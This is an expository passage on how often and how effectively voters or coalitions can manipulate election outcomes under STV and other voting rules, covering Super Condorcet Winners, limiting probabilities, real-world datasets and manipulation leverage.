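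Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had wanted the kind of guarantee that cryptographers seek, under which every fast program fails on all but a negligible share of cases, meaning a share smaller than every inverse polynomial. The bounds for larger m rule out this guarantee on uniformly random profiles for any voting rule that is far from the exceptions. A voter can test every reordering of four neighbouring names on a ballot with at most 24(m − 3) counts, which is 408 for 20 candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation* shows that, under such a rule, some voter who does this will find a ballot that works in at least an inverse-polynomial share of profiles.

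The theorems do not show that a fast program usually succeeds. With n = 1,000,000 voters, a method that worked on one profile in n^3, or one in 10^18, would satisfy a polynomial bound. If some voter could manipulate one profile in a thousand, that method would still miss almost every opportunity. Friedgut and colleagues add that a few voters might be able to manipulate easily while most could not. They also note that no such theorem can hold for every distribution of votes, because some distributions contain only profiles that nobody can manipulate.

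### Two arguments from 2006

Two other lines of work tried to show that a program would usually succeed. *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007), the journal version of a 2006 paper, tests programs on distributions that concentrate on difficult elections. Such a "junta distribution" must keep the problem NP-hard, make both "yes" and "no" answers reasonably common, and give no possible election a negligible probability. It must also treat all candidates except the coalition's favorite alike and exclude elections that the coalition could win by voting identically. Procaccia and Rosenschein hope that a program that usually succeeds on these elections will also usually succeed on ordinary ones.

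For weighted coalitions with a fixed number of candidates, Procaccia and Rosenschein found a greedy program that fails on only a small share of elections drawn from one junta distribution. The result covers Borda, veto and similar rules that award points by position, but not STV. They acknowledged that their choice of distribution "may be controversial". They showed that the program also usually succeeds on uniformly random elections, but nobody had proved that success on a junta distribution carries over to other distributions in general.

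Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, gave an even simpler program that works with any rule whose winner is easy to compute:

1. Fill in the manipulators' ballots in any way and call the winner x.
2. For each other candidate y, rank y first and x last on all the manipulators' ballots and run the count.
3. Stop as soon as someone other than x wins.

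In the eleven-voter election, suppose the manipulator starts with the ballot b, c, a, which elects a. Ranking b first and a last gives the same ballot. Ranking c first and a last elects c, so the program has found both possible winners after three counts.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the program always finds every candidate the manipulators can elect if exactly two candidates are possible winners and the election is weakly monotone. Weakly monotone means that, for any two candidates x and y, if the manipulators can elect y, then ranking y first and x last on all their ballots at least prevents x from winning. The proof is short, so the argument depends mainly on how many manipulable elections meet both conditions. They argue that most should, because a vote for a candidate ought to help that candidate, and in a large electorate a close race among three candidates is much rarer than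 one between two.

They tested this on elections in which voters' rankings varied at random around one "correct" ranking. With three candidates, more than 70% of manipulable elections met both conditions under every common rule they tried, and the share often approached 100% as the number of voters grew. With five candidates, the share approached 100% for every rule except STV. STV's lower share may be partly due to their test, which assumed that more than two candidates could win an STV election whenever the manipulators could change who was eliminated in two different rounds.

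The elections that Bartholdi and Orlin used to prove hardness in 1991 can fall outside the conditions, so the program has no guarantee for elections of this kind. In the 24-candidate example, only c and w can win, but a ballot that ranks c first and w last still elects w if tie-breaking eliminates each ā_i before a_i.

### One voter under STV

A single ballot can change an STV result only if it changes an elimination, which requires two candidates to be within a vote or two of each other. Under impartial culture with n voters, the gap between two candidates' scores is typically on the order of √n. With three candidates and a million voters, two given candidates are usually several hundred votes apart in the first round, and are within one vote of each other about 0.15% of the time. The chance of a manipulation therefore falls roughly as 1/√n. Friedgut and colleagues note the same rate for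 plurality, where a manipulation requires a near-tie for first place.

Carrasco and colleagues compared rules under a different model, impartial anonymous culture. It makes every possible tally of the rankings equally likely, so lopsided results are much more common. With two candidates and 100 voters, a 100 to 0 result is as likely as a 50 to 50 one. They took the profiles where two given candidates tie and calculated the share in which a voter could exploit the tie.

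With three candidates, the share is 0.199 for STV and 0.285 for the Coombs rule, which works like STV but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Their draft gives 0.0623 for plurality, which looks like an error because it contradicts their statement that plurality is more manipulable than STV. Under plurality, a tie between a and b can be manipulated whenever c is behind them, and a direct calculation gives 11/27, or about 0.41.

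With four candidates, Carrasco and colleagues report manipulation frequencies of 0.260 for plurality, 0.150 for plurality with runoff and 0.114 for Coombs. For STV, the frequency is 0.120 for manipulations with three candidates left and 0.049 for manipulations with all four, or 0.169 together. They conclude that STV is the least manipulable of these rules, but their four-candidate figures clearly support this only in comparison with plurality. The figures do suggest that a strategic STV voter should look at the three-candidate round, where manipulations are more than twice as common as in the four-candidate round. Carrasco and colleagues advise voters to ignore every other round.

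### Super Condorcet Winners

Like a single voter, a small coalition can rarely manipulate the result when there are many voters. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026), Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that if at most B of the n voters can take part, the chance of a manipulation falls roughly like B/√n. The result is different if a coalition can include everyone who prefers the new winner.

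Researchers had found for decades that STV resists such coalitions better than most rules, but they had no general explanation. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) gave one based on the Super Condorcet Winner. An ordinary Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, with more than half of the votes in each pair. A Super Condorcet Winner must also have more than a third of the votes in every set of three candidates and more than a quarter in every set of four. In general, a candidate s is a Super Condorcet Winner if, for every set K of two or more candidates that includes s, more than n/|K| of the n voters rank s above everyone else in K.

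Such a candidate, s, always wins under STV when voters are sincere, because s has more than the average score in every round and so is never last.

No coalition can change this. Suppose one succeeds in electing x instead. Then STV eliminates s in some round. Let K be the set of candidates still in the count at the start of that round, which includes x because x goes on to win. The voters who truly rank s above everyone else in K all prefer s to x, so none of them belongs to the coalition, and their ballots still count for s. There are more than n/|K| of these voters, so s has more than the average score and cannot be last, which contradicts its elimination in this round.

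For example, suppose 40 voters rank a, b, c, another 35 rank b, a, c, and 25 rank c, a, b. Candidate a beats b by 65 to 35 and c by 75 to 25, and has more than a third of the first choices. The 35 voters who prefer b to a want a eliminated before the last round. But a keeps 40 first choices whatever they do, which leaves 60 for b and c together, so one of them has at most 30 and is eliminated first. If b is still in, a wins the last round by 65 to 35.

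The proof depends on STV eliminating only the candidate in last place. Under plurality with runoff, a coalition can eliminate s by pushing two other candidates ahead, even if s is well above the average.

In an example election with four candidates and 1,200 voters, each of the 24 possible rankings appears on 50 ballots, and the tie-break elects c. The 600 voters who prefer a to c form a coalition in which 420 rank a first and 180 rank b first. The scores are then 420 for a, 330 for b, 300 for c and 150 for d. Under plurality with runoff, a and b advance to the runoff, where a wins by 620 to 580. Small changes in the ballots would not overturn these margins, and almost every large random electorate is close to this balanced one.

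STV eliminates only d on the same scores. Candidate c then has 400 votes, exactly a third, and the coalition cannot raise both a and b above 400. The coalition could do so if c had slightly less than a third. When the rankings are this evenly balanced, the outcome depends on whether the sincere winner is slightly above or below the average in each set of candidates.

### The limiting share for STV

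De Panafieu and colleagues proved that, under impartial culture, the probability that STV is open to coalitional manipulation exactly when there is no Super Condorcet Winner tends to 1 as the number of voters n grows. In the proof, they suppose that the sincere winner c has a below-average score in some set K of candidates, and they build a coalition from voters who rank c last. Some of these voters change their ballots so that STV first eliminates everyone outside K. The others then even out the scores of c's rivals in K until all of them are ahead of c. STV then eliminates c, and every member of the coalition prefers the new winner, whoever it is. The number of ballots they need to change grows only slightly faster than √n, so their share of the electorate tends to 0.

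The problem is now to find the probability of a Super Condorcet Winner. For three candidates, this takes only a few lines. Candidate s has to meet three conditions: more than half of the votes against a, more than half against b, and more than a third of the first choices. Under impartial culture, s's expected share in each case is exactly the required one. For large n, the three deviations from it follow a joint normal distribution. The first two have a correlation of 1/3 with each other, and each has a correlation of 1/√2 with the third. The probability that all three are positive is

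1/8 + (arcsin(1/3) + 2 arcsin(1/√2))/(4π) ≈ 0.277.

Each of the three candidates has a probability of 0.277 of being the Super Condorcet Winner, and no two can be at once, so one exists with probability 3 × 0.277, or about 0.831. A coalition can manipulate the remaining 0.169 of elections. In slightly more than half of these, about 0.088 of all elections, no candidate beats both of the others. In the rest, some candidate does but has too few first choices to be a Super Condorcet Winner.

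With m candidates, each candidate has 2^(m−1) − 1 such conditions, or 15 when there are five candidates and 511 when there are ten. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated the limits numerically for up to 14 candidates.

| Candidates | STV | Plurality with runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.785 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.962 | 1 |

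The share of STV elections that a coalition can manipulate stays below 1 for any number of candidates, though it approaches 1 as the number grows. Few rules do as well. Kim and Roush showed in 1996 that the limit is 1 for maximin and for every rule that awards points by position, including plurality and Borda, except veto. But with ten candidates, STV's advantage under impartial culture is modest, since a coalition can manipulate seven elections in eight.

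### Electorates that lean one way

Impartial culture assumes that voters as a whole favour no candidate. Durand studied a model called perturbed culture, in which they lean slightly towards one candidate. Each voter has a fixed ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise.

Let s be the candidate at the top of the fixed ranking. Under plurality, the expected share of first choices for s is θ + (1 − θ)/m. For any other candidate, the coalition of voters who prefer that candidate to s has an expected share of (1 − θ)/2. The coalition wins if its share is larger, which happens when θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2). As n grows, the probability that a manipulation exists tends to 1 below this threshold and to 0 above it. For plurality with runoff, the threshold is (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

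| Candidates | Plurality | Plurality with runoff | STV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 23.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.9% | 0 |

STV's threshold is always zero. In any set of k candidates that includes s, the expected share of first-place votes for s is θ + (1 − θ)/k, which is more than 1/k for any θ above zero. In a large enough electorate, s is therefore almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner. With ten candidates, any lean toward s, however small, reduces the limiting share of manipulable elections from 0.88 to zero.

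The electorate size needed depends on the lean. Random variation in the votes is of the order of √n, while the lean adds about θn votes, so the lean dominates only when n is much larger than 1/θ^2. A lean of 1% therefore requires far more than 10,000 voters and gives a committee of twenty little protection.

Perturbed culture also has only one favoured ranking, whereas real electorates often have several large factions. The earlier example with a, b and c on a line had eleven voters, but it works the same way with eleven million. Candidate b beats both of the others head to head but has only 27% of the first choices, so STV eliminates b and elects c. If slightly more than 500,000 of a's four million supporters rank b first, b wins instead. A larger electorate with the same proportions would be just as open to manipulation.

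Durand therefore also looked at real preferences, using one dataset from Netflix and another from FairVote, the American organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| No coalition can manipulate STV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

A coalition could manipulate STV in about 4% of the profiles in both the Netflix and FairVote datasets, far below the rates for random rankings. Nearly all the other profiles had a Super Condorcet Winner, which prevents such manipulation. The effective samples are smaller than the number of profiles, because Durand generated the profiles by slightly altering 2,243 real ones from Netflix and 162 from FairVote. The FairVote percentages therefore depend on a fairly small number of elections.

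### Regret after the vote

An election counts as manipulable in these rates if some group could have changed the result, even if the group had thousands of members with no means of coordinating. The members would have had to know roughly how everyone else was voting, agree on who should cast which ballot, and trust one another to do it. De Panafieu and colleagues accept that coordination on this scale may be unrealistic, so they interpret the rate as a measure of how often a group of voters could regret voting sincerely once they saw the result.

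Alaska's August 2022 special election fits this reading. Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but he had only 28.5% of the first choices, so there was no Super Condorcet Winner. Some Palin supporters could have elected Begich by switching their first choice to him, so they had reason to regret their ballots, whether or not they could have organised the switch beforehand.

The share of manipulable elections therefore poorly predicts how often people will manipulate. It better indicates how often STV gives a group of sincere voters a result they could have improved by voting differently.

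### How many honest votes a lie is worth

The frequency of manipulation also doesn't measure how much a manipulation achieves. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare a voter who lies with one who votes sincerely and brings along like-minded friends. A rule's "manipulation leverage" is the number of extra sincere ballots needed, in the worst case, to guarantee the voter a result at least as good as the best lie would produce.

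In one example with 21 voters, a single manipulator can change the STV winner. The manipulator ranks a, b, c, d, and another voter ranks d, a, b, c. Five voters rank b, c, d, a, five rank c, d, a, b, and nine rank d, c, b, a. Sincere ballots elect d, the manipulator's last choice. If the manipulator ranks c first instead, STV eliminates a and then b, and c beats d by 11 to 10.

Suppose the manipulator votes sincerely and brings friends who cast the same ballot. With up to three friends, candidate a is still eliminated first and d still wins. With more, a survives the early rounds, but if c loses every tie and d wins every tie, the ballots for b and c transfer to d, giving d 20 votes. The manipulator then needs 20 friends to raise a's total to 21. Under Borda, d beats c by 45 points to 44 when everyone is sincere, and the same lie makes c win by 46 to 45. Two sincere friends would produce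 the same score.

Berker and colleagues proved that STV's leverage can reach n − 1, which is enough for the voter and their friends to form a majority. Plurality's leverage is about half as large. Borda's leverage is m − 2 regardless of how many people vote, and no rule that treats all voters alike and makes it possible for any candidate to win can guarantee leverage below m − 2 for every size of electorate.

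Measured by leverage, Borda does much better than STV in large elections, but coalitions can manipulate Borda far more often than STV under impartial culture. Both results can hold because leverage describes the election most favourable to a liar, however rare that election is. In the 21-voter example, the lie is so powerful only because b and c are tied on five first choices each, so one ballot decides which of them faces d.
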